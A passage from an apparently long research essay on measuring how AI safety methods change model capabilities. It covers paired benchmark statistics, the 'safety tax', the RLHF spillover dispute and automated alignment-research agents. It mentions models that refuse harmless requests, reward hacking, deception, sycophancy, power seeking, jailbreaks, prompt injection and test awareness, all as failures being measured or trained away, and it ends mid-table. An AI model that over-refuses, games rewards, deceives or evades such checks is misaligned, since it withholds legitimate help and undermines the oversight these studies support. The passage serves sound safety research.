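If both models answer the same questions, most of this error cancels, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong still matter. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that when the two models are equally accurate, the standard error becomes

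√(f/n)

where f is the flip rate, the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. Their own test looks only for losses, but the formula works in both directions.

A change must be at least about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The table gives this minimum for models that answer about 70% of questions correctly.

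| Questions | Different questions for each model | Same questions, 20% flip rate | Same questions, 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.8 points | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 2,000 | 4.1 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |

Pairing the answers takes no extra work, and at a 10% flip rate it helps as much as asking four times as many questions. The flip rate was typically about 12% in the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected, nearly all of them between compressed models and their originals. Safety training probably changes more answers than compression does, so 20% may be more realistic.

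Many popular tests are far too small for this purpose. GPQA-Diamond, the subset of GPQA that most papers use, has 198 questions, and AIME 2024, an American maths competition, has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Having each model answer every question several times makes smaller changes detectable. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, ten answers per question lower the smallest detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5. Related questions make small changes harder to detect. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a true standard error three times what the simple formula gave.

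For an equivalence test, the number of questions depends on the margin m:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × f / m²

Showing that a gain is below 2 points takes about 1,550 questions at a 10% flip rate and 3,100 at 20%. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of success if the true change is zero. If there is a small gain, the number of questions needed grows quickly. Singh uses the same formula for margins in both directions, but the chance that both one-sided tests succeed is only about 60%. Restoring the 80% chance takes about 39% more questions.

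### Differences between training runs

Testing two trained models on more questions measures the difference between them more precisely, but it can't establish whether the method caused that difference, because training runs that differ only in random seed also produce different models. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, for example, two seeds of one configuration differed significantly in a paired test.

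If s is the standard deviation of scores between training runs, the standard error for a comparison of single runs is roughly

√(f/n + 2s²)

The second part doesn't shrink as n grows. If runs vary by 1 point, a researcher with unlimited questions still couldn't detect a change smaller than about 4 points. Training each version eight times would lower that minimum to about 1.4 points.

Scores on some tasks vary much more than that. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared a more efficient way of fine-tuning models with the standard way, over eight pairs of runs. For one model, the two methods were equivalent on GSM8K even at a 1-point margin. On a test of writing database queries, the same model's scores differed by only 0.30 points on average, but scores with the standard method varied by 2.6 points between runs. The confidence interval ran from −2.04 to +2.64, which was too wide to show that the methods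 were equivalent within 2 points. With that much variation, a researcher comparing single runs could reliably detect only a change of about 10 points or more.

Repeating every run several times takes a lot of compute, especially because each method also needs a control. But methods with the same starting model and budget can share one set of control runs.

### Measured losses and gains

These results come from four papers published in 2025 and 2026. The third column matters as much as the last because a proper capability delta requires a comparison with other training of similar cost.

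| Method and model | Capability test | Compared with | Scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain data, s1.1-32B | average of three reasoning tests | untouched model | 63.4 → 56.3 | −7.1 |
| DirectRefusal data, s1.1-32B | same | untouched model | 63.4 → 32.5 | −30.9 |
| Calibration training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | average of six other tests | ordinary training | 53.9 → 56.2 | +2.3 |
| Calibration training on maths, Qwen2.5-7B | average of five other tests | ordinary training | 52.5 → 50.9 | −1.6 |
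| The same with a warm-up | same | ordinary training | 52.5 → 43.8 | −8.7 |
| RECAP, 8 billion parameters | MATH500 | same data, no flawed openings | 82.2 → 83.6 | +1.4 |
| RECAP, 14 billion | MATH500 | same data, no flawed openings | 88.8 → 90.0 | +1.2 |
| SAVeR², 1.5 billion | average of five tests | untouched model | 45.9 → 47.4 | +1.5 |
| SAVeR², 7 billion | same | untouched model | 65.5 → 64.8 | −0.7 |
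| SAVeR², 14 billion | same | untouched model | 73.3 → 73.8 | +0.5 |

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the largest capability losses. They trained a reasoning model five times over on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The SafeChain responses contain long reasoning, while the DirectRefusal responses all contain the same short thought followed by a refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8% with SafeChain and to 0.8% with DirectRefusal. But DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary chat model it was built from, which averaged 40.8.

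A loss of 31 points is far too large to be noise. There was no control, so it is less clear how much of the loss comes from safety. Training on 1,000 harmless questions with one fixed short thought might have done much the same damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which shorter reasoning led to a better trade-off between safety and reasoning, so the shortness of the thought may not explain the loss.

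The tax also depends on the model, so a single number for SafeChain's tax would be meaningless. When Huang and colleagues trained three models on SafeChain, the models lost 7.1, 1.0 and 8.1 points on GPQA. They suspect that the second lost so little because both it and the SafeChain responses came from DeepSeek, so the training hardly changed how it reasoned. When Peng and colleagues used SafeChain as a baseline on two other DeepSeek models, the smaller lost 1.6 points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, and the larger gained 3.2.

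Calibration training raised scores on other tests by 2.3 points when the model was trained on HotpotQA but lowered them by 1.6 when it was trained on maths, so there is no good reason to expect it to raise capability in general. Damani and colleagues also tried a version in which the model first studied 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version had the best calibration on the other tests, but its accuracy there was lower than even the original model's. They suspect that this warm-up made the model forget things.

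RECAP has the best evidence for a capability gain, since Peng and colleagues used a fair control and averaged three runs. But they measured gains of only 1.4 and 1.2 points, and with 500 questions and a 10% flip rate, the smallest reliably detectable change is about 4 points. Confirming a true gain of 1.4 points would take about 4,000 questions. Their other maths results are consistent with a small gain, because RECAP never scored below the control across two models and three tests. A gain is also plausible because the trained models go back and correct their own reasoning more often, which should help with any hard problem.

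Sun and colleagues describe their method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". By their own definition of the tax, the 7-billion-parameter model still lost 0.7 points on average. The 14-billion-parameter model's average rose, but only because gains on other benchmarks outweighed a 3.1-point fall in its MMLU score. Sun and colleagues also trained the models on maths and coding problems, so the gains may not have come from the safety data at all.

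Even when a study has a control, the control can be biased. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding text about AI systems to the pre-training data and found that average capability scores fell by 2 to 4 points. The paper notes that other researchers had tuned the original data on several of the same benchmarks. Almost any addition to data tuned this way would probably lower the scores.

### What a delta leaves out

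A saturated test can hide a method's capability gains. Peng and colleagues' larger control model scored 97.19% on GSM8K, so no method could have added more than 2.81 points. An equivalence test with a 3-point limit on gains would be pointless, because no gain could exceed the limit. RECAP raised the score to 97.77%, a gain of only 0.58 points, but it made about a fifth fewer errors. Comparing error counts helps show such gains, though a harder test would be better.

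The delta can also be zero when a model improves on some questions and gets worse on others. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A safety method could make a model worse at easy problems and better at hard ones without changing its score, and the hard ones probably matter more for risk.

A measured loss of capability can also be misleading, because a model that refuses harmless questions scores lower even if it could answer them. The model in the truthfulness experiment that declined most of its maths problems may still be able to solve them, and anyone who trains the refusals away may get that ability back.

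Most of these papers tested maths, coding and factual questions, but a method might also affect abilities they didn't test, such as planning, persuasion or work that takes many hours. The effect also depends on how people use the model. Damani and colleagues had their calibrated model answer each question many times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. The winning answer was right more often than with a simple majority vote, so better calibration can make a model more useful even when its accuracy on single answers doesn't change.

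Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models, and the effects may not carry over. The results for SAVeR² at three sizes went up, down and up again, so they show no trend to extrapolate. Sun and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and its MMLU score fell by 1.3 points. That run used 1,024 chips, and adding a control run with equal compute would have doubled the computing needed.

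Even a perfectly measured difference in capability scores describes only the models the researchers trained. For example, Peng and colleagues suggest trying flawed openings on maths problems to make models better at maths, but the present scores can't show how well that would work.

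## Effects of a finding beyond the model it was tested on

Training InstructGPT on human preferences lowered its scores on several reading and translation tests, so the method's capability delta on those tests was negative. OpenAI then used the same technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after launch. Some researchers blame RLHF for much of the commercial race that followed, which nobody could have predicted from the reading and translation scores.

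Findings that involve no newly trained model have no capability delta to measure, and some interpretability findings went unused for years before engineers used them to make models more efficient. Even a failed attempt at safety research can advance capabilities. In *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research at the leading AI companies, Ngo (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, who led early work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback. Irving's team struggled to get the models to obey instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

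Other findings advance capabilities only in combination. In 2021 OpenAI was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. John Schulman, who worked on it, gave safety reasons for the project, roughly that models able to look things up would be more honest. The browsing was unreliable, but the project also produced a question-and-answer format and a lot of code. OpenAI combined these with ideas from InstructGPT to make ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A capability test of WebGPT would mostly have measured its browsing, which OpenAI dropped.

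A safety finding can also change what developers are willing to release. Suppose a company accepts a 5% chance that a model causes a serious accident, and a new method halves that risk for any model without changing its abilities. The company can now release a stronger model that would have carried a 10% risk without the method. The method's delta is zero and accidents are as likely as before, but the public is using a more capable system. *Notes on risk compensation* analyzes this problem formally and finds that a developer's response can cancel some, all, or more than all of the benefit of safety work.

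### How much sooner

Downstream spillover is the capability progress that others later make by using a finding. The natural unit is time:

spillover = date a capability arrives without the finding − date it arrives with the finding

"Without the finding" means that the world reaches the same result some other way, usually because a rival has the same idea later.

The four findings below are hypothetical, and each exists from month 0. A certain product requires both the finding and a large enough model, and takes six months to develop once both exist.

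| Finding | Improvement it brings | Rivals would have it by | Large enough model by | Product arrives | Product would have arrived | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | large | month 1 | month 0 | month 6 | month 7 | 1 month |
| V | small but necessary | month 24 | month 0 | month 6 | month 30 | 24 months |
| W | large | month 24 | month 20 | month 26 | month 30 | 4 months |
| Z | large | month 12 | month 20 | month 26 | month 26 | none |

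Finding U brings the product forward by only a month, though it might make its inventors famous. Finding Z does not change the date because everyone was waiting for a larger model anyway.

People disagree about how much it slowed AI progress that chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) didn't become widely known sooner. Conjecture's post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* points out that a small group around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the technique a few years before most people did, and argues that this gap slowed progress drastically. One critic replied that the technique caught on at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay made almost no difference. Testing the prompts on models from that time could partly settle the question.

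Some findings speed up research in general, and their effect lasts even after rivals catch up. If a finding makes research faster by a fraction s, and rivals would have had it r months later, then later milestones arrive sooner by

s × r / (1 + s) months

A 10% speed-up saves about three days if rivals would have matched it within a month, and about two months if they would have taken two years.

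The answer also depends on which teams we imagine absent. Suppose three safety teams would each make the same finding, in months 0, 1 and 2, and nobody else would make it until month 24. Removing the first team alone would delay the finding by a month, and removing either of the others alone would not delay it. Each team therefore makes little difference on its own, but removing all three would delay the finding by two years.

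### The dispute over human feedback

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023. He had wanted to get a basic method working before trying more ambitious ones that build on it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. He thought the work had advanced capabilities only a little, because imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and because companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered commercially. He later guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

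In the best-known reply, a commenter argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. The commenter added that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Christiano answered that OpenAI had built ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and released it in a way that let far more people try it, that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

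Christiano and the critic were closer on the numbers than their tone suggested. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, largely because the extra money went to companies aiming directly at human-level AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. By the critic's estimates, RLHF therefore accounted for at least four to eight weeks of that time, before subtracting anything for what rivals would have done.

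Several comparisons give evidence of how much RLHF mattered to the product, but all of them have flaws. One is between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on examples of good answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, and ordinary test questions don't show how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it.

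The critic cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for erratic and hostile replies. If Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, it showed what ChatGPT might have been like without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft didn't use RLHF was an outsider's guess, and Sydney may instead have behaved this way because Microsoft did the supervised training badly.

Ngo also cites a result from InstructGPT, in which OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo treats the larger model as one that had already been trained on example answers, but OpenAI's sentence mentions only GPT-3. If that means GPT-3 without any post-training, the result shows that post-training helped greatly, but not that RLHF was responsible. OpenAI had also trained the small model to please its labellers,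 which probably gave it an advantage in the comparison.

Christiano thought that Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have come up with RLHF or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman cared about safety too and might have been talked out of it. Ngo extends this objection to the whole industry, concluding that most of the people who might have developed RLHF anyway were also researchers who said they were motivated by safety, like the three teams above. Irving, for example, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic also presented the work as alignment research in its early RLHF papers.

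Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said of Sparrow, "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy." This is decent evidence that a lab focused on capabilities could have overlooked RLHF for a while, though it doesn't show for how long.

One reader of Christiano's essay objected that if others would soon have developed RLHF, his work did little for safety either. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot" and that most scientific work has its effect this way. That seems right, but it applies to the harm as well. A researcher who discounts the harm because others would soon have done the same work has to discount the safety benefits too, unless those benefits depend more on timing.

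Christiano discounted the downsides because of the idea of an overhang of abilities that AI could easily have but that nobody has yet developed or noticed. Using them up early speeds up progress now but slows it later, when safety researchers have more realistic systems to study. One defender of this view guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring the dangerous stage forward by only half a year. If a year near the end is worth twice as much as a year now, the two effects cancel.

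Ngo objects that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else, usually the supply of chips, would hold progress back. Christiano himself writes in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) that automated AI research might improve fast enough to overcome limits on computing power. He thinks the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, there is much less reason to expect early progress to slow later progress.

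To support his case, Christiano would need to show that a chatbot made from the same base model, with the best available supervised training, would have kept its users and withstood abuse about as well as ChatGPT did. Dated plans showing that capabilities teams were about to try something like RLHF would also help. His critics would need to show how much of the investment followed from RLHF rather than from the convenient chat window, and how much sooner that money brought about any particular capability. Someone could still run the chatbot experiment with old models, but it wouldn't reproduce the public's surprise in late 2022.

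### Citations, adoption, ratings and compute

Nobody can observe the world without a finding, so people use proxies. The most obvious is the number of citations from capabilities papers, which shows that capabilities researchers noticed the finding and perhaps used it. The first citations may appear within months, but a useful count takes years. Many citations only acknowledge earlier work, so someone has to read the papers to find the ones that use the result. Citation counts also miss some influence, because companies leave much of their work unpublished and researchers take some knowledge with them when they change jobs. Irving couldn't tell his new colleagues at DeepMind about OpenAI's unreleased models, but according to a history that Ngo quotes, his arrival tipped DeepMind towards building large language models. Heavily cited topics also tend to have many people working on them, so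 the most cited findings may be the ones that rivals would have made soonest.

Adoption in released models is stronger evidence because a developer has to think a method is worth the resources it takes. But this evidence can take years to arrive. Christiano's team began its RLHF work in 2017, and ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Companies also often keep their training methods secret, so people had to guess how Sydney was trained. Most importantly, adoption doesn't show whether a good substitute was available. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all adopted RLHF, which is about as much adoption as a finding can get, and people still disagree about whether it sped up capabilities by days or by months.

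Expert ratings take only hours or days to collect, and experts can consider uses that don't exist yet. The x-risk sheet is one way to structure such a rating. But even after ChatGPT's release, when Christiano and his critic knew most of the same facts about it, their estimates differed by a factor of roughly four to eight. Predictions made in advance are likely to be worse. Hassabis expected RLHF to fail, and Christiano expected methods like debate to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than those methods turned out to need. Ngo thinks people inside AI companies are especially prone to motivated reasoning about what would have happened without them, so a finding's authors shouldn't be its only raters.

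Compute-equivalent gain, which Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023, is how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement as a given technique. To calculate it, a researcher needs to know how scores normally rise with compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds b points to a test score and the technique adds Δ points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(Δ/b)

For b = 8 and Δ = 4, the gain is 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If developers double their compute every six months, they would take about ten months to get the same improvement by scaling alone. Converting improvements to compute makes different techniques easier to compare, and requires only a measured capability delta and a trend to compare it with. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed, such as better prompts and tool use, were worth more than a fivefold increase in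 training compute.

Small measurement errors become large on this scale. If the 4-point improvement could be anything from 2 to 6 points, the gain could be anything from 1.8 to 5.6. The gain also depends heavily on the test. Taken at face value, the InstructGPT comparison implies a gain of more than 100 in labellers' preferences, assuming that both models were trained on similar amounts of text. On the reading and translation tests where scores fell, the gain was below 1. The spillover is the full ten months above only if nobody else would have found the technique in that time. Compute-equivalent gain also measures only the size of an improvement, and size was the column of the earlier table that had the least to do with the result.

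### Spillover in a model of frontier compute

Researchers can avoid the measurement problem by assuming a level of spillover in a formal model and working out the consequences. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one AI company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and paying customers. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe without taking too much service away from customers or delaying any capability by more than 12 months. At the start, capabilities research gets 50% of the computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The company takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the top human experts.

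In one scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These figures follow from assumed risks and are not estimates of the real chance of catastrophe. Gan also finds that, at least among the simple rules tested, the regulator loses little by fixing the shares of compute before knowing how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities. This spillover changes how much the regulator gives up under a rule, so a different allocation may prove feasible once the size of the spillover becomes clear.

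The equation for capability progress helps to explain why:

speed of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, K is total compute, and φ(F) reflects how much better a model of capability F is at research. The exponent ε is 0.5 in the main scenario, so halving x lowers the speed by about 29%. If the compute is taken from customers instead, x doesn't change and every capability arrives on schedule.

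That changes if some safety research doubles as capabilities research. A simple way to include this, which is not Gan's own version, is to add a fraction σ of the safety share to x. Now suppose the regulator triples the safety share from 5% to 15% at the customers' expense. With the other numbers unchanged, and φ adjusted so that the original allocation still takes 18 months, the company finishes early by:

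| σ, the fraction of safety research that doubles as capabilities research | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 days |
| 50% | 15 days |
| 100% | 28 days |

The effect is modest even at 100%, because capabilities research already has most of the research compute and adding more brings diminishing returns. Whether finishing early is bad depends on other assumptions. In Gan's model, finishing early can bring customers better service sooner and shorten their exposure to risky systems, but it also leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. The danger in the model ends when the company reaches the final capability level. If the finished system would in fact be the most dangerous one, the days lost by finishing early are more harmful than the model implies.

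The model also includes only one company and represents its rivals by the 12-month deadline. It therefore leaves out how RLHF spread, which was through people who took it from one company to another. Estimating σ would also require separating safety research from capabilities research, which Gan considers harder than detecting how much compute a company uses.

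## What automated safety research already measures

At least one large automated study has run capability tests on every method its agents submitted. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of AI agents to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and proposed 1,601 training methods. A program tested the resulting models for both safety and capability. Those results are most of what a researcher needs to look for capability externalities, but the program used the capability scores only to check for losses in capability.

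### How the agents work

Before a team starts work on a failure, four other agents survey published methods for fixing it. Five research agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chooses an idea, describes it in a short paper without results, and submits the code. Another copy of Claude reads the code and blocks any method that uses benchmark questions or learns from a stronger model's answers. The agent then gets one high-end chip for about 30 minutes to train a small open model. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the whole team sees the score on a leaderboard.

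The safety score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 1, that is

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.90, for example, closes 75% of the gap. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the shares' product, so shares of 90%, 60% and 40% give 60%. If a method leaves any benchmark unimproved, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't do well by working only on the easiest one.

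The table shows the best method for each failure. The last column gives the capability losses for which Chen and colleagues provide figures.

| Alignment failure | Model trained | Safety gap closed | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 10.0 points on maths |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 9.5 to 12.0 points on following instructions |
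| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | same |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | same |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 5.0 points on maths |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 9.5 to 12.0 points on following instructions |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | no figure |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 9.5 to 12.0 points on following instructions |
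| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | no figure |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | no figure |

For each of the ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also improved safety on a benchmark the agents never saw. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on, although the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

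### A check for large losses

The capability check uses a fixed sample of questions from three tests:

- **MMLU:** 300 of the 14,042 exam questions. The model doesn't write an answer. The scorer looks at which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as most likely to come next.
- **GSM8K:** 200 school maths problems. The model writes out its working, and the scorer compares the last number it writes with the right answer.
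- **IFEval:** 200 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length. A response counts as correct only if it follows every instruction in the prompt.

All three together take minutes on one chip, so the evaluator can run them again for every method. It puts a 95% confidence interval around each score and applies one rule:

reject the method if, on any test, the top of the trained model's interval is below the bottom of the untrained model's interval

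This rule is lenient. Suppose the untrained model solves 70% of 200 GSM8K problems, which gives an interval of about 64% to 76%. If the trained model solves 60%, its interval is about 53% to 67%. The intervals overlap, so the method passes. The evaluator would reject the method only if the score fell to about 57%. Chen and colleagues estimate that a method can lower the score by roughly 11 to 13 points before it fails, and acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

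A paired test could detect smaller declines in the same data. If 20% of the answers flip between right and wrong, a 10-point fall on 200 prompts is about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. By that standard, at least five of the ten winning methods probably made their models worse at following instructions. IFEval scores fell for all ten methods. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand tries. The results aren't fully independent, since they share the same prompts and some share a model, but ten declines together are still much stronger evidence than any single one.

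The five largest falls in instruction-following are also close to the limit, possibly because of how the team chose the winners. Agents compete for the highest safety score among methods that pass, so a method that loses nearly as much instruction-following as the limit allows may have an advantage over one that loses less.

The capability check does catch serious damage. The only human idea for reducing power seeking closed 23% of the safety gap but failed the check, so it counted as zero. In a separate experiment on a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, 24 of the 227 models scored by the evaluator failed the maths test. These 24 included the four models with the highest safety scores, though another check would have rejected those four anyway for refusing too many harmless requests.

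Anthropic announced that Claude had improved the safety benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", but added that the team had checked only a limited set. The paper's first version likewise described the agents as "preserving general capability", which a later version changed to "largely preserving". The later version also dropped "Reliably" from the title and restricted the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The figures for instruction following are the same in both versions, and the later wording fits them better.

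### Gains pass unnoticed

A check like this is one-sided because a method can fail it only by lowering capability. A method that raised a model's MMLU score from 50% to 80% would pass, and the agents would receive the same verdict as for a method that changed nothing. Nobody would get an alert, even though the evaluator had already calculated both scores. A two-sided check would flag large gains as well as large losses.

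The published results have the same gap. Chen and colleagues describe MMLU scores as "flat or higher" for eight of the ten winning methods, and describe GSM8K scores the same way for seven. They give figures for two of the losses on GSM8K but for none of the gains on either test. A chart shows the ten winning methods' scores before and after training, so a reader could estimate their gains by eye, but it doesn't cover the nearly 1,600 other methods. The team has released its code and benchmarks, so anyone who reruns the experiment could save the gains along with the losses.

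Most of the capability gains are probably small. The agents had only half an hour of training per method, and the typical training set had between 300 and 2,800 examples, depending on the failure. About 63% of the methods also included something to preserve general ability, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The team also banned the agents from using a stronger model as a teacher, which is one of the easiest ways to improve a small model. The ban was meant to ensure that any safety gain came from the agents' own methods.

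However, the check may steer agents towards research that capabilities developers would want. In its team's survey, one agent working on sycophancy wrote an entry about training a model without making it forget its general abilities, and recommended one technique as a "cheap, literature-supported way to buy back capability margin". Every developer wants to stop models from forgetting during training. If an agent found a much better way to do it, the three capability tests might show only that one small model hadn't got worse.

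A safety score can also partly measure a capability. SummEdits, the unseen benchmark for hallucination, tests whether a model can tell if a summary is consistent with the original text. It was introduced as a test of factual reasoning. A model that reads more carefully should do better on it, and the capability check does not test reading separately.

### The smallest gain these tests could show

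The simplest two-sided check would also flag any method whose interval lies wholly above the untrained model's. For a model that starts at 70%, this would flag only measured gains of at least about 10 points on MMLU and 12 on the other two tests. Comparing the two models question by question would detect smaller gains. The table's figures come from the usual formula for paired answers, with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level.

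| Test | Questions | Fall from 70% that leads to rejection | Smallest detectable gain, 20% flip rate | Smallest detectable gain, 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 300 | 11 points | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| GSM8K | 200 | 13 points | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| IFEval | 200 | 13 points | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Average of all three | 700 | no rule | 4.8 points | 3.4 points |

The average is more sensitive than any single test, but a loss in one ability can hide a gain in another. This is a real risk here because instruction following fell for all ten winning methods, while maths and knowledge mostly held steady or rose.

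Even the average would miss many of the gains that researchers have measured for safety methods. Gains as small as the 2.3 points from calibration training on HotpotQA, or RECAP's 1.4 points on competition maths, would usually go undetected. The 7.1-point gain in software repair that came with alignment data was larger, but none of the three tests involves software.

Using more MMLU questions would be the easiest improvement, because the model doesn't have to generate any text. With all 14,042 questions and a 20% flip rate, the smallest detectable gain would fall to about 1.1 points. But if training runs varied by 1 point, a single run could reliably show only gains of about 3 points or more.

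A two-sided check would also need to use control runs, not the untrained model, as its baseline. Otherwise, gains that almost any training produces would count as effects of the safety method. The team used only five target models, so the methods could share five sets of controls, one for each model.

The scoring rules can also change a model's score when its capabilities haven't changed. Suppose a method for reducing concealed uncertainty teaches a model to end each answer with "I'm 90% sure". On GSM8K, the scorer would take 90 as the model's answer and mark it wrong. The MMLU scores avoid this problem because the scorer doesn't read text from the model.

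### Larger models and newer tests

MMLU and GSM8K date from 2021 and IFEval from 2023. Their age is partly an advantage for testing models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which still get many of the questions wrong and so have room to improve. A test of long software projects would be closer to the abilities that worry people, but a 2-billion-parameter model would probably fail nearly all of it with or without the safety training. The team applied a similar condition to its safety benchmarks, using one only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9.

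Effects on planning or on work that takes many hours can therefore appear only in larger models. The team applied its winning methods to models up to 4.7 times as large but reports only safety results for them.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. The team rejected training data that made any of the ten alignment failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was being tested. The paper gives no capability scores for the model after this training.

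A capability gain would matter far more in a frontier model than in one with 2 billion parameters, but the three standard tests would be much less likely to show it. Even the 14-billion-parameter control model in the RECAP experiments solved 97% of GSM8K, so a frontier model has almost no room to improve on that test.

The team's experiments on larger open models show that a gate can be much more sensitive than the capability check. For GLM-4-32B, an AI judge rated each conversation from 1 to 10 for unnecessary refusals. The untrained model averaged 1.011, and the winning model only just passed with 1.047. Of the 73 models that the gates rejected in that run, 69 failed for refusing too much. Because the judge gave nearly every conversation a 1, the ratings had little noise and the gate could detect even a tiny increase. Capability scores vary much more from question to question, so a capability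 check needs far more questions to be equally sensitive.

All the extra gates in these experiments are also one-sided. They reject models that refuse more, produce more nonsense, notice more often that they are being tested, or get worse on one of the ten failures.

### ReSI and its fixed gate

*ReSI*, an automated system from October 2026, repairs a single model over several rounds. In each round, attack programs try to get harmful answers from the current model. An AI research agent based on GPT-4o then tries different ways of training the model on the successful attacks. The safest version that passes what the paper calls a Pareto gate becomes the starting model for the next round. The gate has three conditions:

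- attacks succeed less often than against the current model
- compliance with harmless requests ≥ the original model's − ε
- instruction following ≥ the original model's − ε

Here ε is a fixed tolerance. The gate uses the measured scores without confidence intervals, so a close case can pass or fail by chance.

Comparing each new version with the original model prevents losses from building up. If the gate compared it with the previous version instead, a model could lose up to ε in each round, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which went through three successful rounds, could have lost up to 3ε. But the conditions have no upper limit, so gains can build up from round to round.

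The gate also doesn't test knowledge or reasoning, which the team measured separately. Ministral, a 14-billion-parameter model, passed the gate twice, although by the end its score had fallen from 71.2% to 66.2% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and from 73.4% to 70.1% on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3.6-27B gained 3.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, or six questions out of 198. Changes this small on GPQA-Diamond could easily be noise, but even much larger ones would not have affected whether a model passed the gate.

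When a version fails the instruction-following gate, ReSI can lower the learning rate, train for less time or add more general training data, which can include maths problems with worked solutions. A failure can therefore lead ReSI to add ordinary capability training, and the gate doesn't limit how much the model improves.

The August study's check and ReSI's gate would disagree about some methods. In this table, each method improves safety and has one large side effect:

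| Side effect | August study | ReSI |
|---|---|---|
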